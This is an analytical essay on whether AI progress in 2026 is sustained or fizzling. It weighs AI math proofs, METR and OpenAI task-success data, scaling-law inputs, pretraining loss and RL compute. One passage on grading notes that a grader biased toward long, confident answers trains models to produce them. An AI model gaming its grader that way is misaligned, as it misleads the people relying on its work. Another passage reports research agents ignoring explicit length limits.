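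The neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's method to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through far more moves than a person could. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, he used Claude to sort the steps of five formal proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof drew on 12 fields, more than any of the other four, and 29% of the links between its steps connected different fields. Zador concludes that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. He is not a mathematician, and his program sorted the steps by the names of files and results, so the classification is only a rough guide.

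Even if Zador is right, the proof doesn't support the idea that progress will soon stall. There are more than 800 million ways to choose 12 fields out of 35, so combinations won't run out soon. A blind search couldn't find the right one, either. If a proof depends on 12 decisions, each with ten plausible options, there are a trillion possible routes, more than seven times the number of tokens (130 billion) that OpenAI's agents wrote for the entire Navier–Stokes proof. A system that succeeds with so little text must be good at guessing which routes are worth trying, which is a large part of what people call mathematical insight.

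In March, Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected fields. If mathematicians find such a connection in the shortened proof, Claude and Alpöge will have met the second condition without inventing a new type of mathematics. The Hadwiger proof is also hard to dismiss as brute force. It takes about six pages of elementary geometry, and Google says its system discovered the central idea, which concerns the thin band around a solid that two opposite lamps leave in shadow. The system then found a way to light that band with six more lamps, which people had missed for almost 70 years. Because humans edited the proof, it is hard to know how clear the original argument was.

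The mathematics writer Kit Yates goes further in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), comparing the proof to Move 37, which startled experts in the board game Go when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016. He thinks AI has now overtaken people in what may be the hardest mental work. That conclusion is premature, because the best-known result still depended on an expert's guidance. AI's ability is also uneven within mathematics. On 19 November, the day before Alpöge's announcement, Quanta Magazine described the race to find elliptic curves of high rank, meaning equations with unusually rich sets of fractional solutions, as a sign of AI's current limits.

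### Discoveries outside mathematics

A comparable discovery in biology or chemistry would be stronger evidence that models can handle new problems in general, because experiments are slow and expensive, so laboratories can test few ideas. If one idea in a thousand works and a laboratory can afford to test ten, picking at random would produce a success about 1% of the time. If one of a model's ten suggestions worked, the model probably understood something about the problem. In mathematics, by contrast, a company may discard thousands of failed attempts at little cost.

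In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new system of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, 2026). But a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude (The New York Times, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). If Claude's main idea came from those findings, the episode shows that it can help with research already under way, which is useful but much less surprising. The discovery counts for more if Claude predicted something the group had not found.

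A complete record of what the model received, and when, would settle much of this question. It would be even better if a company published a model's predictions before anyone tested them and let a laboratory with no stake in the result run the experiments. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents came close to the first step. They wrote up theoretical results in five fields and proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth, but by late September nobody had run them. If several of those experiments worked, and specialists agreed that they would not have thought of them, it would be much harder to argue that models can find new ideas only where a computer can check the answer.

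## Whether gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgement and real work

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks a proof. A lawyer may not find out whether a contract holds up until a dispute years later, and a manager may never find out whether the plan she turned down would have worked. People who trust benchmarks expect skills learned on checkable tasks to improve this kind of work too, while skeptics expect models that are superb at programming and mathematics but mediocre at much else. If the skeptics are right, all the well-known measures of AI progress could keep rising while AI falls well short of transforming society.

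### Why reinforcement learning depends on the grade

Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of graded attempts, because a sound approach can fail through bad luck and a single attempt shows little. Automatic tests can grade a bug fix in seconds. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. If it takes six months to judge a direction, a developer can't grade ten thousand such choices.

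A person or another model can grade the work sooner, but mistakes in the grades are expensive. Suppose a grader marks each attempt as good or bad and is right with probability q in both cases. The difference between the average marks of good and bad attempts then shrinks by a factor of 2q − 1, and the number of attempts it takes to detect that difference grows by roughly

1 / (2q − 1)².

Training with a grader who is right 90% of the time takes about 1.6 times as many attempts as training with a perfect one, and training with a grader who is right 60% of the time takes 25 times as many. These figures assume the grader's mistakes are random. If the grader consistently prefers long, confident answers, further training mostly produces longer, more confident answers.

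Judgement is hard to train directly, so progress in it depends largely on whether other training improves it. There is some evidence that progress in one field comes with progress in others. METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but that those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models see poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. But METR also found that horizons in other fields were growing exponentially, from different starting points. A field behind by a factor of 100 is less than seven doublings behind, or about two years if it improves as fast as software has recently.

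According to thezvi, Anthropic said in November that Fable 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained the model to do. This is evidence that gains carry over to new tasks, but success at a robot task such as unscrewing a bottle cap is still easy to check. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus suggests the harder test of asking a model to watch a new two-hour film and discuss its main plot points sensibly, and no program can reliably grade such a discussion.

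On OpenAI's FrontierScience test, GPT-5.2 did much worse on open-ended research tasks than on checkable, olympiad-style science questions, but longer reasoning helped almost as much on the research tasks. According to The Decoder, its score rose from 67.5% at low reasoning effort to 77% with longer reasoning on the olympiad-style questions, and from 18% to 25% on the research tasks. The odds of success therefore increased by a factor of about 1.6 on the olympiad-style questions and 1.5 on the research tasks.

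### METR's tests of judgement

METR knew that its original tasks left out judgement. Its researchers wrote, in a passage Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". METR also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. For example, a program can pass all its tests but be so badly organised that colleagues wouldn't want to maintain it.

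In November 2026, the update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and tests of judgement relevant to automating AI research. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The same article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both can be true if an evaluation can clear the bar without being useful. In that case, models got better at designing evaluations during the year but had not yet designed a useful one.

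The improvement matters because a count of useful designs would probably have been zero in both years. A test can miss progress by being too hard as well as too easy. But a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" can't be converted into doublings, so the result doesn't show whether judgement is improving as fast as programming. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

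METR's evaluation of Opus 5.5 in September also included both kinds of work. METR examined whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. The five tasks included the contest to train a language model quickly, which yields a number, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a conceptual reasoning test drawn from a dataset of rated arguments. If METR gave both tasks to each new Opus model, it could see whether gains on the first came with gains on the second.

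METR had ten business days of access and called the evaluation preliminary. It drafted the summary under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. With five tasks and one round of testing, the evaluation is better suited to detecting a dramatic change in a model's abilities than to measuring a trend in its judgement.

### Two papers that the experts rejected

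Kirgis, Kapoor, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested judgement over days instead of hours. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. AI agents then had six days, thousands of dollars in credits and computing power to answer the questions and write their own papers. Because the original papers were unpublished, the agents could not have seen the answers in training or found them online. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

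The original authors unambiguously rejected both AI-written papers. The team then spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them quickly after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals on the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When an AI reviewer criticised their drafts, often for the same faults the experts later found, the agents mostly added caveats.

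Some of the other failures have little to do with judgement. Both agents finished with hours to spare and less than half of their credits spent, though their instructions encouraged them to use the budget. They also ignored explicit limits on the paper's length. A computer can check budget use and length, so developers could train models to do better at both. Abandoning a promising idea too early looks harder to fix, because somebody first has to know that the idea was promising.

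Two rejections are weak evidence about how often such papers would fail. Even if reviewers would accept 78% of them, they would reject both of the first two about 5% of the time. The logs are more informative than the count because they show similar mistakes in both runs. But the study had no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and other researchers given only six days might also have written papers that those authors would reject.

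Kirgis and his colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They add that some of the team are well known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They recruited co-authors with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on their early choices. A reader commenting on the post noted that the software around the model affects how it budgets time and when it stops, so better software might fix some of these faults without changing the model.

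### OpenAI's record of its own work

OpenAI has the best public data on real work because it records what happens when its researchers give tasks to coding agents. It estimates how long each task would take a person and how often agents succeed on their own. In its November figures, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

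OpenAI may not have counted success the same way throughout the year. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September report still needed human intervention. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* notes that OpenAI updated its methodology for November, so it would be a mistake to join the two reports into a single curve.

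An agent with a 46% success rate may succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If OpenAI's tasks are similar, researchers can learn which ones to hand over, and agents will be more useful to them than you would expect from the average.

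Success also varied a lot by kind of work:

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks in building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

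Agents have the lowest success rate in the table on code that serves a model to customers, even though a computer can check whether that code runs fast and correctly. They do well at answering technical questions, which are harder to grade automatically, so a simple division between checkable and judgement tasks doesn't explain the results. Answering a question is probably a shorter task, and serving code has to fit into a large system that the agent knows little about. The length of a task and the background knowledge it requires may matter as much as whether a computer can grade the result.

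The figures are weaker evidence about judgement, because researchers seldom delegate it to agents. Agents took on more work at every stage of research between January and August, but they still rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some pretraining researchers said they had worked out solutions together with Codex, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

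### How far real work falls behind the charts

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* partly because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google now show that the time horizon is itself badly misleading. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

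He estimates that, for the same level of reliability, benchmarks imply tasks 33 times as long at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. That is almost nine hours for OpenAI and just over six for Google. He projects these figures from scores on the Epoch index, using a rule of thumb that five points double the 80% horizon. They look reasonable. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in April, and reaching nine hours takes slightly more than one doubling, or about six points. At 14 points a year, that would take five months, until September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

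Naam also adjusted OpenAI's reported figure upward, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. This correction can be large. If one task in ten is impossible, an overall success rate of 80% means agents complete 89% of the possible ones. On curves of the kind METR uses, the 80% horizon for possible tasks would then be two to three times as long as the raw figure. Naam says the uncertainty about this correction doesn't change his conclusions much, which is believable given a gap of 33.

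Differences in how people estimate task length could explain far more of the gap. METR times people who are new to the project, whereas an experienced researcher already knows the code and the earlier discussions. If OpenAI and Google based their estimates on their own specialists, who worked ten times as fast, the gaps would shrink to factors of 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings each. But ten is the highest figure Naam mentions, so the remaining gap is probably larger.

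Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart would predict. OpenAI's published figures support him, but they also show that whether the gap is widening depends on the level of reliability. The table shows the results of fitting METR's kind of curve to the four success rates for March and October, treating the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

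| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The 50% horizon on real work doubled about once every five months. METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months and would have grown by a factor of 3.8 over the same period, so the gap between the two widened by a factor of only about 1.5. At 80% reliability, the gap widened by a factor of about three if METR's 80% horizon grew as fast as its 50% horizon.

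The 80% figures are much less certain, because they extend the curve to tasks far shorter than the ones it is based on. If success on the longer tasks had been 32% in October instead of 35%, the 50% horizon would rise by only 6%, but the 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 28. Worse results on long tasks would lengthen the 80% horizon because they would make the curve steeper, which implies better results on short tasks. Naam had month-by-month data, so his estimate is better than this one, but any 80% horizon will be sensitive to the shape of the curve.

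Someone who expects steady growth can reply that a doubling every five months is fast by any ordinary standard. They can also argue that the figures understate progress, because researchers give better models harder tasks. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers assigned longer and more complex work as the year went on, and OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. Suppose agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 30% on hard ones, while the share of easy tasks falls from 80% to 30%. Their overall success rate then drops from 50% to 45%.

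Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. The mix of tasks can also change in the agents' favour, because researchers learn what agents do well and stop giving them other tasks. OpenAI could find out which effect is stronger by giving a random sample of October's tasks to the models it had in March. Until it does, its data are good evidence that agents became more useful to researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

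METR acknowledges in its January note that test designers mostly choose tasks just beyond what current models can do, so scores on those tasks should rise faster than success at work in general. METR also mentions SWE-Lancer, a test on which OpenAI found no correlation between a task's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours a programmer needs, so task length may predict difficulty less well on other kinds of work than on METR's tasks.

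Naam is therefore probably right that models are improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. His evidence doesn't support the stronger conclusion that progress on real work is nearly flat, because that conclusion depends on the 80% figures.

### Output that people use and pay for

Outside the AI companies, software output has grown much less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). If both percentages apply to the same programmers, each release now takes more than twice as much coding activity as before.

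Much of the extra code may be of little value, as one would expect if models are better at writing programs than at judging which programs are worth writing. But releases also depend on people to review, test and make decisions, and those people have no more time than before. Downloads are an even less direct measure of quality, because users have limited time and wouldn't download twice as many apps even if every developer released twice as many good ones. The study is better evidence that society is slow to benefit from AI than that the models have stopped improving.

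In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was three times for speed, but between 1.4 and two times for value, depending on the wording. The difference makes sense because some tasks now take so little effort with AI that people do them even when they matter little. For example, a researcher can now make a polished interactive dashboard in an afternoon without improving the project.

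Even the lower figures may be too high. Few of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on more than one question. It could see public results from two, and was confident that both were exaggerating. Respondents estimated their gain at 1.3 times a year before the survey and 2 times when surveyed, and they expected 2.5 times a year later. Even these users therefore expected the yearly increase to shrink slightly.

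Revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer, but high revenue doesn't show that AI models' judgement has improved. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Customers wouldn't keep paying that much for something useless, and some of them can compare the bill with what they get, but they may be paying mostly for programming and other work they can check. Companies also buy tools in the hope of later gains. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

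A model with a better score isn't always more useful, even to an enthusiast. In *AI #197*, thezvi judged in December that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways. He kept using Opus 5.5 for most things, although it ranked below Astra on Artificial Analysis' index. He is one user with particular habits, but a preference shared by thousands of paying customers would be evidence that an index doesn't measure something they care about.

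### What the next year could settle

OpenAI's figures from March to October support two conflicting forecasts for October 2027. If the odds of success on two-to-four-hour tasks keep rising at the same rate, agents will complete about 84% of them, which would put the 80% horizon above two hours. If the 80% horizon itself keeps growing as slowly as it did in the rough calculation above, it will be only about 25 minutes. A horizon near two hours would show that Naam's slow trend was temporary or came from the way he measured it. If the horizon is instead near 25 minutes, agents will still be too unreliable for even short pieces of real work, whatever their benchmark scores.

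The comparison would be much more convincing if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each gave every new model a fixed sample of past tasks and timed some of their own staff on the same tasks.

The most useful way to test judgement would be to repeat the study by Kirgis and his colleagues with more papers and without telling reviewers which ones AI wrote. If experts rejected 20 out of 20 AI-written papers, the true acceptance rate would be unlikely to exceed about 14%. If they accepted AI papers as often as papers that human researchers had written under the same limits, it would be very hard to argue that training on checkable tasks does nothing for judgement. METR could test evaluation design in a similar way, by mixing AI designs with human ones and recording which ones its staff chose to run.

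The fizzle view would gain most if METR's coding horizon grew to several hundred hours by autumn 2027 while reviewers still rejected nearly all AI-written research and success on a fixed sample of real tasks barely rose. AI would then be improving quickly at a kind of work that makes up only part of the economy. If its performance on both real work and judgement improved but stayed a year or two behind its benchmark results, the steady-growth view would explain the results better, and the gap would be more a delay than a limit. Growth in software releases and in the share of firms reporting higher profits would help show whether that delay was getting shorter, but both will probably respond late because companies need time to reorganise work around a new tool.

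## Whether the inputs behind the gains can keep growing

To judge whether a rise in scores will last, we need to know what caused it. Suppose two companies each gain 14 points on the Epoch index in a year. One finds better methods without spending more than the year before, while the other spends five times as much on the methods it already had. Their scores follow the same curve, but the second company can repeat its gain only by multiplying its spending by five again.

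### Five inputs and how they combine

Developers can improve a model with more training compute, more or better data, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning or more inference compute. Researchers often combine training compute and algorithms into one quantity:

effective compute = C × A,

where C is the number of calculations in a training run and A is how efficiently the algorithms use them, compared with some base year. If A doubles, a company needs half as many calculations to train an equally good model.

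Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, in line with the 200% annual improvement that Cotra's 2020 model missed, then effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold a year. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would still triple each year. Assuming that every tenfold increase in effective compute brings the same improvement, progress would continue at about 41% of its old pace (log 3 / log 15). In practice it would probably slow down more than that, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms.

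Working out how much each input contributed to past gains is harder. METR (2026) notes that estimating the contribution of AI's own research requires also estimating the contributions of human research and training compute. These estimates also come late, because the gains are visible only in a finished model.

### How fast the inputs are growing, and what limits them

Training compute grows because companies use more chips at once, run them for longer and buy better ones. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. The largest data centres use nearly a gigawatt, roughly enough for a million American homes. Epoch AI expects these trends to continue through 2030. After that, training becomes very hard to pay for. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2026, an equivalent run at this rate of growth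 would cost $150 billion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2032.

Chips could become the limit sooner. Todd thought in the spring that the price of computing might be rising, which would happen if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. But a rush of new customers would also raise the price, and a higher price doesn't show whether processors, memory or electricity is scarce.

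The figures on money are better, though they differ between companies. Toyo Keizai's *『米国会社四季報』編集長が解説､巨額IPOのアンソロピックとスペースXの決算から見えるAI相場を動かすカネの流れ* reports that Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17 billion in the third. That is a 48% rise in three months, compared with 37% for a cost that grows 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic rents about 325,000 chips from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, which would take more than a fifth of its third-quarter revenue. It also sold shares in November, for $81 billion according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* and $107 billion according to dpa-AFX's *'WSJ': OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht*. Either sum would cover the SpaceX rent for at least five years.

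OpenAI's revenue appears to have stalled. Citing the *Wall Street Journal*, dpa-AFX reports that it was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and some 20% below the company's target. Axios had reported nearly $70 billion in September, also from unnamed sources, so the level is uncertain. dpa-AFX attributes much of the shortfall to a slow start for GPT-6.2. Any customers who moved to Anthropic would still be paying for AI, so one company's stalled revenue is weak evidence that money for the whole field is running out.

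The Chinchilla recipe gives a rough estimate of how much text future models will need. If compute grows fivefold a year, the ideal amount of training text grows about 2.2 times a year (the square root of five). Starting from the 30 trillion tokens LeCun mentions, a model three years later would need about 335 trillion. Companies can reuse text, buy it or have models write it, though OpenAI's attempt to train Orion on AI-written text went badly. The AI100 panel's warning about data is therefore reasonable, but companies disclose so little about their training data that it's hard to say when it might come true.

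Better algorithms have no such obvious limit. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers race to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance on standard hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the time has dropped from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two, a 33-fold gain in 82 steps. METR roughly estimates that each 1% gain in speed takes 16 hours of human work. At that rate, the whole improvement took about 5,600 hours, or three years of one person's time. That is very little work for such a large gain, but some tricks that speed up a tiny model may not help a huge one.

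### The scaling law for pretraining loss

The scaling law given earlier used computing power alone. But the loss also falls predictably with model size and data, as Weng (2026) explains in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, and a common version of the law gives each its own term:

loss = E + a / N^α + b / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that no model can remove, and researchers fit the other constants to experiments.

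Because the terms are separate, we can calculate the effect of a shortage of text. Suppose both terms equal 0.1 and both exponents are 0.3. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a company with 100 times as much compute can make the model ten times larger and train it on ten times as much text. Each term then halves, and the removable loss falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the company has no more text and uses all the extra compute to make the model larger, the removable loss falls only to 0.125, and it can't fall below 0.1 however large the model gets.

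### OpenAI's perplexity series

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models predict text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives their log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that it kept out of training. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, you look up the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm and average the results:

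log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

If a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three correct tokens, its log-perplexity would be 0.77. A perfect predictor would score 0. The last column of the table converts OpenAI's figures back into a typical probability (the geometric mean).

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
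| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the series of pretraining losses, leaving out an unreleased internal OpenAI model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Almost all of the earlier decline came from the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4's perplexity, although it came almost three years later. GPT-4.5 did better because it was larger, and steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

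So the employees who complained about pretraining in 2024 were describing a real problem, at least at OpenAI. Raschka takes the series as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing, which is right for 2026 but not for the years just before. Pretraining has also continued to improve at Anthropic. In December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also falls over time.

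Some of the trend's shape may come from how the loss was measured. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, according to thezvi, who doubts it but notes that the sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.01 instead of 0.91. If OpenAI didn't correct for such a change, it could have hidden progress after GPT-4, but it would not explain the fall in 2026. A larger share of code in the training data could explain some of that fall, since OpenAI measures the loss on code.

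The series also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. The models that solved open problems had reasoning training that GPT-4 lacked, so the gap between 0.91 and 0.76 can't explain all of the difference in ability.

The lowest loss that models can reach, the floor, is also unknown. With α = 0.05, as in the earlier scaling example, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 37 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0, and about 9,000 times as much if it is 0.5. Near the floor, the loss curve would flatten even while models were improving quickly, so a plateau in perplexity would be poor evidence of a fizzle.

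Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of time on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether OpenAI's 2026 improvement came from more compute or better methods. Pachocki credits mostly long-term research and investment in computing, and says AI itself contributed less. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up, because it had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, when it fixed the problem, got the benefit of two years of research and unused computing power all at once.

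The two accounts are compatible, but gw's implies that the recent pace won't last. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to 0.69 in five to six months. If 2026 was mostly catching up, the average since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, is a better guide, and the same step would take more than a year and a half.

### Whether reinforcement learning gave a one-time boost

While pretraining stalled at OpenAI, reinforcement learning took over as a source of gains. It used little compute at first, so companies could increase that compute very quickly without raising their total budgets much. If its share of training compute goes from 3% to 12% to 48% in successive years while the total grows fivefold a year, compute for reinforcement learning grows 20-fold a year. After that its share can only about double, so in the long run its compute grows no faster than the total. If every tenfold increase brings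 the same gain, slowing from 20-fold to fivefold growth cuts the yearly gain from reinforcement learning by almost half.

*METR Time Horizons*, the LessWrong post that predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, makes this argument about time horizons. If the horizon doubles every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, it ends up about ten times longer than it would have been, a lead equal to two years of growth at the old pace. Models keep that lead, but growth then returns to the old pace. The timing is consistent with this argument, since Epoch AI finds that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

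The boost may have reached different companies at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A chart of the whole field could therefore show a long acceleration even if each company gets the boost only once.

But a one-time boost should fade, and by nostalgebraist's account OpenAI's rate stayed roughly constant after the jump. Pretraining may have hidden the fading, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly in early 2026, just when the gains from reinforcement learning were due to weaken. Companies could check this by applying this year's reinforcement learning to an old base model and measuring how much the model improves.

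Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) are more optimistic about how much room for improvement is left. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they find it plausible that further training could turn today's base models into a Superhuman AI Researcher without better pretraining. If they are right, reinforcement learning could still improve models substantially even if it slowed considerably.

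### Paying for longer answers

According to *METR Time Horizons*, Ord argues that inference compute has been the main driver of recent gains, in which case progress should soon return to its pre-2024 pace. In a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum thread about his series on AI and compute, he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

The argument is persuasive because a company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model. If each tenfold increase in inference compute produces the same improvement, a company can get three such improvements by raising its spending from 10 cents a task to $100. The fourth would raise the cost to $1,000 a task, which is more than many customers would pay a person to do the work.

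Longer tasks cost more because the model has to reread its earlier work. In Epoch AI's example, the stored context in an Opus 5 request costs 45 cents at 900,000 tokens and 5 cents at 100,000. Over 200 requests, that context would cost $90 instead of $10. Developers can limit this cost by having the agent summarise its notes, as OpenAI's Codex does by default, though a summary may lose something useful.

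The best reply to Ord is that the price of a given ability can fall. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task less than three months after Astra came out. A customer willing to pay Astra's price could buy 6.7 times as much work from Sol for the same money, which is most of another tenfold step. Gains from inference can continue without customers paying more per task if prices keep falling like this, but Ord's slowdown should follow fairly soon if they stop.

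Prices are an imperfect guide to costs. thezvi quotes estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 monthly Claude subscription allows up to $11,726 worth of Opus 5.5 use at the rates Anthropic charges developers. Either those rates are far above cost, or Anthropic loses money on its heaviest subscribers, or both. A price cut could therefore reflect a lower profit margin rather than a model that is cheaper to run. A better measure would be the computing a model needs to complete a fixed set of tasks.

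### Chosen and forced slowdowns

Developers also slowed themselves down in 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. Anthropic later postponed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, so a company could present a technical problem as caution. It accepts that the start date moved, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

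The two kinds of slowdown should leave different traces if companies publish enough data.

| What outsiders could measure | Developers choose to pause | Chips or money run short | Text or ideas run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for training | Falls although chips are available | Grows more slowly because companies can't get or afford more | Keeps growing |
| Improvement for each tenfold increase in compute | As before | As before | Shrinks |
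| What happens when the pause or shortage ends | Fast catch-up | Growth resumes as supply recovers | No catch-up without new text or methods |

The catch-up comes from what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If companies limit their models' capabilities but continue their research, they accumulate better algorithms they aren't using. When the limit ends, they can apply these algorithms all at once, and progress may return close to the old trend.

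A catch-up alone can't prove that a slowdown was deliberate. According to gw, OpenAI's pretraining also stalled and then caught up, and it stalled because OpenAI failed to make larger runs work. It would take records from before the stall to show whether the company held back a run it could have completed or tried one that failed.

The length of a pause also limits how much of a slowdown it can explain. At 14 points a year, losing six weeks of progress would lower the best score on the Epoch index by 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in a single frontier score. Pauses could fully explain a best score seven points below the trend in late 2027 only if they had held back the frontier for about six months. Companies that blamed pauses for a shortfall could let an outside evaluator check the claim by sharing their training plans in advance and the logs of what they ran afterwards.

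## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

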